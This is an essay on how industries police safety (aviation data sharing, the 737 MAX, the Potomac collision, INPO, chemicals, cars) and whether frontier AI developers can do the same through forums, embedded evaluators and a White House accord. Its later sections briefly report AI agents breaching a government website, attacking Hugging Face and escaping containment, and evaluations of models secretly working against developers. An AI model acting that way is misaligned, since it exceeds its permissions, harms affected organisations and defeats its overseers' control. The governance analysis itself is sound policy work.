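As accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer to learn from, so it began to study errors that had not yet hurt anyone. Often only the crew knows about such an error, and a pilot who reports one could lose their job or licence. Limits on how employers and the FAA can use these reports encourage pilots to make them.

The oldest of the main reporting schemes, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, dates from 1976. NASA runs it so that the regulator, the FAA, does not learn who filed a report, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which managers, the union and the FAA review each report together. If they accept a report, nobody can use it as a basis for discipline. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. The protection does not cover gross negligence, crime, drug or alcohol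 use, or deliberate falsification.

Since 2007 the industry and the FAA have also pooled data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organization, combines crews' reports with readings from aircraft and radar, removes details that identify people or companies, and gives participants the results. An airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing a rival's records. By 2016 the carriers supplying data accounted for 99 per cent of US airline operations, according to the FAA. In 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

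Participants in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) share more information because outsiders have limited access to it, and even accident investigators face limits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Under a 2012 agreement, it may ask ASIAS only about specific accidents involving US airlines. ASIAS's executive board must approve each request and review the information before the NTSB publishes it.

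### The 737 MAX

The FAA also relies on companies when it certifies new aircraft. It authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, because its staff could not examine every part themselves. This uses the manufacturer's expertise, but these employees still work for the company that wants the approval.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty readings triggered the software repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about how the software worked. Those officials were responsible for training requirements, and because of the deception, U.S. airlines' pilot manuals did not mention the software.

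CAST did not certify the aircraft, so the crashes are not direct evidence against its method. But CAST and delegated certification both depend on companies telling the regulator what they know. Studying past accidents and routine flights reveals little about a flaw in a new design until that design is in service. Both crashes happened abroad, so the figures for US airline deaths do not include them.

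After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, even though an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash followed. A House committee released the analysis in December 2019, and Congress tightened the supervision of delegated employees in 2020. This history matters for AI because Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the FAA, which can depend too much on the companies it oversees.

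### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died, making it the country's deadliest aviation accident since 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

The helicopter was following an FAA route that ran beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the placement of this route first among the causes, along with the FAA's failure to review it regularly and to act on earlier recommendations. The NTSB also blamed an overloaded control tower, the helicopter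 crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

Data collected before the collision showed the danger. In the weeks after it, ASIAS gave investigators a count of close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. From October 2021 to December 2024, they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls for years.

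ASIAS had not identified the airport as unusually dangerous, because its comparisons did not separate helicopters from other traffic. Collision alarms that tell a pilot to climb or descend were less frequent there than nationwide, at 13.9 against 21.7 per 10,000 flights. But the low rate was poor evidence of safety, because the equipment suppresses these alarms below 900 feet on descent, where an airliner was most likely to meet a helicopter.

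A separate FAA program, which searches radar data for risky encounters, flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers classified none of them as near collisions. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on subjective judgement and looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule.

The sharing of data also had large gaps:

- The Army did not take part in ASIAS, although the Defense Department had belonged to CAST from its early days. It had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots in the local brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. CAST had planned to bring helicopter operators and the military into its programmes, AVweb reported when the team announced its goals for 2025.
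- Helicopter operators often did not learn that they had set off an airliner's collision alarm. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.
- PSA contributed data to ASIAS but could not see the radar-based records of close encounters. Its own data took three to six months to appear in the shared system.

The Army therefore did not know how often its helicopters flew too high. In data from January 2024 to January 2025, 49 per cent of flights along the part of the route where the collision happened exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

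More data alone would not have been enough, because some of the airport's controllers had already recognized the danger. After a near collision in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or closing the helicopter route beside the airport. Their superiors did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because its charting rules used "hotspots" only for movements on the ground. A former safety specialist at the tower told investigators that she had suffered retaliation after raising concerns. Controllers used the protected reporting programme and said they felt comfortable with it, so the main obstacle was getting the people above them to act.

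Government regulation was a weaker safeguard than usual here because the FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation. It had set up an internal office in 2004 to oversee its own controllers, but no outside regulator could order it to move the route. The FAA imposed temporary restrictions immediately after the collision. The NTSB made an urgent recommendation on 11 March 2025, and three days later the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts.

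In letters from February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision. It also recommended an independent review of the safety culture in air traffic control and a public audit of its data sharing.

A public database would let outsiders look for dangerous patterns, as King and Lenox could with chemical companies' toxic releases. It need not discourage pilots from reporting their mistakes, because radar records an aircraft's position whether or not anyone aboard reports an error. Confidentiality is much easier to justify for a pilot's report of a mistake than for a count of how often aircraft pass too close to each other.

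### The US Aviation Safety Team

The government and industry have since moved CAST into a larger body, the US Aviation Safety Team, which says it combines ASIAS with the teams for commercial aviation, general aviation and helicopters. A national registry of safety issues is meant to help the body decide which problems need shared analysis and which a single team can handle. Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team* reports that the drone team has also joined.

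The U.S. Aviation Safety Team's *USAST FAQ* attributes the merger partly to the need to identify risks faster and partly to the growing connections between sectors of aviation. The Potomac collision, between an airliner and a helicopter, involved two such sectors. A joint registry could make it harder for each sector to study only its own side of a conflict. But the new body still favours voluntary measures, and none of the teams it combines is military. It would also have to get the FAA to act on warnings about the agency's own operations.

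The FAA is reorganizing too, combining safety management work that five of its divisions had handled separately. That could help a warning from a control tower reach someone who can change a route. It is too early to tell whether either reform prevents accidents.

### Copying the model for cars

The FAA's 2016 summary described its programmes to NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. Two years later, NHTSA and several carmakers formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). For PARTS, MITRE, which also runs the analysis for ASIAS, collects confidential data from the carmakers on what safety equipment their vehicles have and matches it with police crash records.

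In 2022 PARTS published a study of 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers. It found that automatic emergency braking with a driver warning reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49 per cent. Several years earlier, IIHS, the insurers' research institute, had estimated a reduction of about half without partnering with the carmakers. The larger data set made the finding more secure, but outsiders had already shown that the equipment worked.

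Car crashes are common enough for researchers to measure the effect of a single device, which GAO considered impractical for airline accidents. But protected reporting is harder to set up for drivers, because most have no employer or union that could run such a programme and little reason to report a near miss.

PARTS has also copied more of aviation's data sharing than of its joint planning. CAST's members agree on measures and assign someone to carry them out, while PARTS mainly studies how well existing equipment works. Its published results combine the carmakers' data without ranking the companies. That makes it easier for rivals to take part, but buyers cannot use the results to avoid a car with poor brakes, as they can with IIHS's ratings.

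## Whether setting safety norms required making the product

The strict argument for building frontier AI starts from the premise that an industry's binding norms come from the firms that make its product. The table below tests this premise against the seven industries. For each norm, it lists separately who wrote it, who showed it was needed, who could punish firms for ignoring it, and who paid.

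| Industry | Who wrote the content | Who supplied the evidence | Who could impose a sanction | Who paid | Quality of the evidence that harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant operators, through INPO | Operators, partly because the law made them report | Other utilities' chief executives, the mutual insurer, the NRC | Utilities | Fair: large improvements, but no non-members to compare |
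| Chemicals | The trade association | Members, about themselves; later academics, using federal emissions data | The association, which expelled nobody in the code's first decade | Members | Good, but it shows no fall in pollution; mixed on accidents |
| Offshore oil | A trade association and the Center for Offshore Safety | A presidential commission; the companies | Mainly federal regulators | Oil companies | Poor: the government reformed its oversight in the same years |
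| Electrical goods | UL's engineers, later committees that included manufacturers | UL's tests and reports of fires | Insurers, city inspectors, retailers | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | Poor: nobody has isolated the label's effect |
| Cars | IIHS for ratings; federal officials for legal standards | Doctors, university researchers, insurers, federal crash records | Buyers; the federal regulator | Insurers for ratings; taxpayers and buyers for legal standards | The best of the seven, though how much the norms contributed is disputed |
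| Software | Researchers for disclosure deadlines; makers for development practices | Researchers | Researchers, by publishing; now also EU authorities | Volunteers and Google for the search; makers for repairs | Fair for faster repairs, poor for fewer attacks |
| Aviation | Manufacturers, airlines, unions and the FAA together | Accident investigators, crews, flight data | The FAA | Airlines, manufacturers, government | Fair: deaths fell steeply, for several possible reasons |

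Producers helped determine what the norms required in every industry in the table, if only by developing engineering that others copied. Chemicals is the only industry in which producers alone could penalize violators, and they did not use that power.

It is not generally true that setting safety norms requires making the product. For decades, UL's own engineers, who sold no electrical goods, wrote standards that cities put into their building codes. IIHS, funded by insurers, designed the small overlap crash test, gathered the evidence for it and ran it. Nearly every carmaker changed its cars in response, although no law required it. But these industries may have been unusually easy for outsiders. In other industries, outsiders might lack the knowledge to write a sensible rule, access to what it covers, or any way to punish a firm that breaks it.

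### What an outsider has to know

People can know how a product fails without knowing how to make it. IIHS designed the small overlap test by studying crashes and left carmakers to redesign their cars. A security researcher can prove that a flaw exists without being able to write an operating system.

Outsiders may know more about product failures than producers do. A fire insurer sees losses from many makers' products, while each maker sees mainly its own. Manufacturing knowledge matters more when someone has to show that a remedy is feasible. The early federal car standards would have been much harder to defend if GM had not already developed a collapsible steering column.

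Nuclear power is a harder test, because much of the danger lies in how people run the plant. INPO's inspectors need to know how to run one. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, was an enlisted machinist's mate on nuclear submarines and then worked at four nuclear stations for three utilities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO has a staff of 300 and about 60 more people on loan from the industry. By 1990, nine of its top 11 executives had served in the Navy's nuclear programme, as a former insider recalled for the Naval Submarine League. William Lee, INPO's first chairman, told its board that INPO had enough talent to run any of the country's biggest utilities.

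INPO, however, has never run a plant. It hired people with operating experience, but many of them had gained it in the navy, which did not sell electricity. A large market share did not make a utility an authority on safety either. Commonwealth Edison was the biggest nuclear operator, and INPO wrote a damning report on it.

INPO was not independent of the producers either. When it met the NRC in 1980, its directors included executives from utilities in Arizona, California and New England. Somebody also had to run reactors before INPO could hire people who knew how, but the Navy and the utilities already did. A newcomer who wanted better operating rules would therefore have gained little expertise by building another plant.

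### How outsiders got access

IIHS and Google's researchers can buy what they test. UL could not have bought every new heater or fuse before it went on sale, but makers sent in their products because insurers wanted the label. King and Lenox could use the emissions reports that the law required, so they did not have to enter any chemical plants.

INPO's access has depended more on its members' consent. Philadelphia Electric at first refused to show it the files on operators sleeping at Peach Bottom. In aviation, federal accident investigators still need approval from a board of industry and government members to use the industry's shared data. Outsiders who depend on such consent see only what the firm or its partners agree to show, and those parties may be least willing to share bad news.

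Lack of access is therefore a serious obstacle when the danger lies inside a firm rather than in something it sells, though a law can open the firm's records. Outsiders who test a product by buying it have to wait until it is on sale. When IIHS tests a new car model, people are already driving it. To find a fault before release, an outsider needs the maker's cooperation or a legal right of access.

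### Who can punish a firm

Outsiders' sanctions have often been stronger than producers'. Trout points out that insurers can refuse cover, charge more, or decline to pay a claim when the policyholder has broken the policy's terms. Researchers can publish a flaw, and a retailer can stop ordering the product. A trade association has to punish its own members, and antitrust law limits the punishments it can use.

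Some scholars think that industries can nevertheless police themselves well. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, argued that economists had largely ignored this possibility because they study individuals rather than groups, and that theorists of regulation had dismissed it too early. They held that an industry can develop a morality, so that managers feel responsible for safety and answer to their peers for it. Rees had seen this at INPO. But he and Gunningham also counted outside pressure, the state and third parties among the things that make self-regulation work, so their case does not require producers to act alone.

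A more sceptical approach treats a voluntary programme as a club. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reviews research on programmes in which firms promise to protect the environment beyond what the law requires. Members bear the cost of keeping the promise and in return may use the club's name, which improves their reputation with customers, regulators and neighbours. A firm that uses the name without keeping the promise gains the reputation without bearing the cost. To prevent this, a club can use outside audits, publish members' results or punish offenders. Firms may also fall short because they don't know how to comply, in which case training helps more than a penalty.

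Stricter industry codes attract fewer members. In an invented example, a lax code attracts all 100 firms in an industry and makes each cut its pollution by 2 tonnes, while a strict code attracts only 10 and makes each cut 15. The lax code does more good, removing 200 tonnes in total compared with 150. Comparing totals makes sense for pollution because each firm's cuts add to the rest. It is much less useful when one firm alone could cause a catastrophe, because the strict code leaves 90 firms outside and the lax one barely changes what any firm does. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was able to combine demanding standards with full membership because insurance and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made it hard to stay out.

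Some voluntary programmes do change their members' behaviour. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that, among about 3,700 American facilities, those that joined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, complied better with the law. ISO 14001 requires an outside audit for certification. The audits may not explain the better compliance, because Responsible Care began requiring them in 2005 and researchers could detect no improvement. The two programmes also differ in their sponsors and in the kinds of firm they attract, so the comparison cannot show which feature mattered.

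*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides the most direct evidence on government pressure. It studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. A firm that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, while steady inspection gives a willing firm a reason to keep its promise.

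INPO fits only half of this result. The utilities founded it because they feared what Washington would do, and it still became demanding. But the NRC kept inspecting the plants, which is the kind of surveillance that helped in Short and Toffel's sample. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation is thus least reliable at the firms that most need to improve, and they conclude that it cannot replace enforcement. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, raises the possibility that most firms' voluntary compliance depends on somebody coercing the few who would otherwise free-ride.

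*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The effective ones had a competent body in charge, written requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. When one of these was weak, firms complied less. A government agency or an industry consortium could supply all four, and none of them requires the body in charge to make the product. The evidence comes from case studies and interviews, so it cannot measure how much each element contributes.

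### Borrowed engineering and hidden practices

Producers can fairly reply that outsiders have often enforced rules that producers' engineers made possible. The first federal car standards, for example, drew heavily on industry work, and Congress would have had far less to make compulsory if nobody in the car industry had cared about safety before 1966. UL also now has manufacturers on its committees.

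This is a good argument for having careful engineers inside an industry and for consulting them, but it is weaker evidence that they control the norms. GM's work on steering columns did not bind Fiat, and carmakers later resisted a tougher version of the federal rule.

The reply is stronger for operations than for finished goods. A crash test takes a fraction of a second, and its result depends little on whether the maker cares about safety. INPO inspects each site every 24 months, and each inspection takes five to six weeks, Oil & Gas Journal reported. Its teams have to judge whether operators follow procedures when no inspector is there and whether managers listen to bad news. INPO wrote its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* with an advisory group from the industry, and a laboratory that only tested equipment probably could not have written them.

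The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission, addressed this point in *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its report. It wanted more effective government oversight but considered the industry's commitment to changing its own safety culture "most crucial". Its members told the House Natural Resources Committee in 2011 that regulatory oversight alone would not ensure adequate safety.

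Yet the commission did not want the existing producers' body, the American Petroleum Institute, to police the industry. The institute had been writing standards since 1924 and maintained about 500 of them, according to *API is compromised says deepwater report*, an article by the campaign group Oil Change International. The commission called the institute "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", because it worked by consensus and had a record of opposing stricter regulation. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* adds that the commission acknowledged the institute's expertise but thought its role as the industry's chief lobbyist compromised it. The commission wanted a safety institute that retained the industry's knowledge but was separate from its lobby.

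Outsiders have written rules for operations too. Environmental groups including Greenpeace and Rainforest Alliance sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies how companies manage forests. By the time of Potoski and Prakash's review, it had certified more than 150 million hectares in 80 countries. The American paper industry responded with its own programme, and made it stricter when the environmental groups attacked it. It is harder to tell whether the forests are better off, because the council's aim of "environmentally appropriate" management can't be measured as easily as a factory's emissions, and its standards vary between countries.

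In all seven industries, firms that make or run a product probably have more influence over what the rules require. This modest claim is all that remains of the premise, and it falls far short of showing that a careful firm must become a producer, because outsiders can hire people with experience, and the influence is worth little if nobody makes the other firms comply.

### Four conditions

Seven industries are too few to prove which conditions a binding norm needs. Four differences between them nevertheless explain much of why outsiders succeeded in some and producers in others:

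1. Testers can get the product. They can buy it, insurers can persuade makers to submit it, or a law can require access. Otherwise outsiders depend on the firm's consent.
2. People can measure the harm before a catastrophe. Car crashes are common enough to show which designs protect people, and plants release chemicals every day. Fatal airline crashes are too rare for that, so the industry also studies near misses, which help only if someone counts the right ones.
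3. Someone can impose a sanction that costs a firm more than it saves by ignoring the norm. This can be an insurer, a regulator, a large customer or a researcher who is ready to publish.
4. Firms lose when a rival fails. This gives competitors a reason to inspect one another and to share what they learn. The motive weakens if better public relations can protect the industry's reputation as well as better safety can.

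Car buyers could punish each carmaker separately, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did not need carmakers to suffer for one another's failures. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could not buy and test a nuclear plant as IIHS could a car, but utilities feared one another's accidents enough to let its inspectors in. Both organizations still needed someone to penalize companies that did badly. IIHS's bumper ratings changed few cars when buyers ignored them, and INPO's low grades did not change the Peach Bottom nuclear plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut it down.

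## Whether frontier AI developers can police one another

INPO had a few members, who shared a reputation and hardly competed. It also had a mutual insurer, inspectors whom operators respected, and a regulator that could shut down a plant. Frontier AI developers meet only some of these conditions. An accident at one company causes trouble for the others, and two companies have agreed to let in capable outside inspectors. But developers compete for the same customers, have no mutual insurer, and face no American safety regulator that can order them to switch off a model.

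### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to INPO. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it to work on safety and industry standards, according to a Chinese news report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical papers on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and it has raised money for outside safety research. It does not inspect or grade its members, and it cannot penalize one that ignores its advice. A company can stay out without losing insurance or a licence. Trout, who studied insurance as a form of regulation, judged the Forum far from an INPO.

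Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* for building on such bodies. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and say that voluntary initiatives can reduce AI risks by using developers' expertise and resources without overburdening them. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia such as the Forum, and two are for national regulators.

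The argument about expertise is sound, since developers know most about how their models behave during training. But the choice of industries makes self-policing look more promising than it is. Simpson and colleagues picked two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, and both industries had a strong federal regulator. The chemical industry's code and the offshore oil industry's safety centre were also voluntary, and they achieved much less.

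### When one developer has an accident

Governments responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026 by looking at the whole industry. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, Australia's ministers announced plans on 10 November for mandatory safety rules. The rules would bind every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, and a new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into several leading developers. A careful developer therefore has reason to care how its rivals test their agents.

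This does not clearly show that developers share a reputation, because regulators might have pursued each one for its own record. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed containment failures by the end of September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Customers can also tell developers apart. A business that stops trusting OpenAI after an accident can buy from Anthropic instead, whereas no utility gained customers from Three Mile Island.

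### Companies that can stay outside

Six companies signed a White House safety accord in September, so the leading American developers are few enough to meet in one room. But other developers can build frontier AI without joining that group. They need chips and skilled staff, and may be in another country, whereas a nuclear utility needs a federal licence and a reactor that inspectors can find.

Developers that publish their models' weights pose a further problem, because anyone can then copy, run and alter the model. A club could press a member not to publish, but it could not recall the copies afterwards.

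Recent pledges have covered different groups of companies. In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, but Mistral and Cohere had not.

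A group made up only of the leading developers would still cover the most capable models as long as the companies outside it lagged behind. INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, never had to rely on its members staying ahead, because every US nuclear utility joined.

### Competing for the same customers

Competition can stop firms from taking a precaution that would benefit all of them. In an invented example, two developers must each decide whether to delay a new model for three months of safety work. The delay would cost a firm $1 billion in sales. Releasing the model without the work would create an expected loss of $2 billion for each firm, because an accident would hurt both.

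- If customers cannot switch, each firm delays, because $1 billion is less than the $2 billion that its own release would cost it.
- If customers can switch, a firm that delays alone also loses $2 billion of business to its rival. When the rival delays, the firm can release and break even, since the business it wins offsets the added risk, but delaying would cost it $1 billion. When the rival releases, delaying costs $3 billion and releasing costs $2 billion.

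If customers can switch, each firm does better by releasing its model, whatever the other does. Both therefore release, and each expects to lose $4 billion from the two models, although a joint delay would have cost each only $1 billion. Nuclear utilities were closer to the case without switching because they served separate regions. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, calls the case with switching a prisoner's dilemma and thinks it typically needs government regulation.

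Anthropic's scaling policy came to reflect this competitive pressure. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the February 2026 revision dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had never been unconditional, because the earlier text included an escape clause.

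Yet developers did hold back later that year. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In September it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. On 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately called for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses (Grande 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

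The pauses give his view some support. They fit the example if the firm's own expected loss from releasing rises well above $2 billion, as it might just after an accident. They are weaker evidence about developers that have had no accident or do not believe their models are dangerous, and a club would most need to restrain those developers. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

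### Inspectors inside the companies

INPO borrows experienced operators from one utility to inspect another. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, similarly proposed that competing AI developers test one another's models before release. This would bring in people who know the work, but it would also show them a rival's secrets. So far, the companies have turned mainly to outside organizations.

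Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps, the first of which is embedded evaluators. These evaluators would have continuing access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much as an employee does. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it.

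Anthropic began to carry out its pledge a month later with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, since it cannot publish everything. It also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

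The terms of publication matter as much as the access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

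Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. They give each assessor the resources it needs for a particular investigation:

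- Apollo will put six people in OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities.
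- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

These teams are probably respected for their technical skill, as INPO's inspectors were. Because METR is present in both companies, it could notice that one has solved a problem the other still has, though confidentiality may prevent it from passing the solution on. The teams are also far smaller than INPO's staff, and the companies choose who inspects them. Neither arrangement includes anything like the grades that INPO shows to rival chief executives.

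### The White House accord

The nearest thing to government pressure on all the leading developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with weapons, both during training and in use. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor is to assess both the monitoring and the team's checks. An independent committee of the board is to review the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

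The board committee is a promising feature because it lets bad news reach the directors without going through the executives. INPO had no such route at Peach Bottom and had to write directly to the directors. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, points out that the accord relied on the word "should" and set no deadlines. It argues that the signatories already ran all four layers, and that the accord required less than several of them had publicly demanded that month. If Congress later made the same terms law, the companies would have written rules they already met but smaller rivals would have to pay to meet. This warning about who benefits is fair, but it does not make the terms useless, since a company can have a safety team without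 letting an outsider report to its board.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the standards are demanding, because each company sets its own. Auditors of the chemical code had the same difficulty judging targets that members chose for themselves.

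Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord has more force than its wording suggests. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that announces a safeguard and then neglects it might face a penalty. The risk of a penalty would also give companies a reason to promise little. It is a weaker threat than the NRC's order to shut Peach Bottom, which did not depend on what the utility had said in public. Tam reports in *United States* that bills in Congress would let the government suspend dangerous systems, but that none has become law.

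### A standards authority without the state

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a stronger body than the Frontier Model Forum. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed it on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic.

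The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, says the three companies hoped to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, decide who is qualified to audit a developer, and turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices. The founders had not settled whether it would test models itself. Candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

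The comparison with FINRA leaves out that brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it, that it can fine or expel them, and that a federal agency supervises it, which together give FINRA its strength. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the planned authority would have no such supervision and that its enforcement powers were still unspecified in September. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, although a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. Without compulsory membership or a penalty, the authority could resemble Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, more than FINRA.

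The three companies had first wanted a body with federal involvement, but they failed to get one partly because other producers objected. According to 李, a draft White House order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

### What antitrust law allows

Even willing developers may be unable to agree on a pause, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict trade together. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. In the invented example, the two firms can each save $3 billion by delaying together, but a court may see that as rivals agreeing to withhold a product.

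The legal risk depends largely on what the developers agree to do. Adopting a common method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't limit anyone's sales. Agreeing to hold back every model that fails the test does limit sales, and agreeing not to train a larger model for six months limits them even more. The legally safest rules therefore tend to do the least to reduce competitive pressure.

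Companies can also use standards to shut out rivals, as the steel makers did when they voted against plastic conduit. If the leading AI developers wrote a standard that only a company with their budgets could meet, a smaller competitor could sue, as the maker of plastic conduit did. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and called this "moat digging".

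Existing law offers only partial protection against antitrust claims. Holland & Knight cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of some joint research, and suggests that companies involve the government and perhaps seek a new exemption from Congress. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in his essay. A waiver that covered safety rules and required the companies to publish them would answer part of Ferguson's objection, because excluded rivals could see and challenge the terms. Antitrust concerns delayed the tie between INPO and insurance but did not prevent it, although INPO never needed utilities to agree to sell less electricity.

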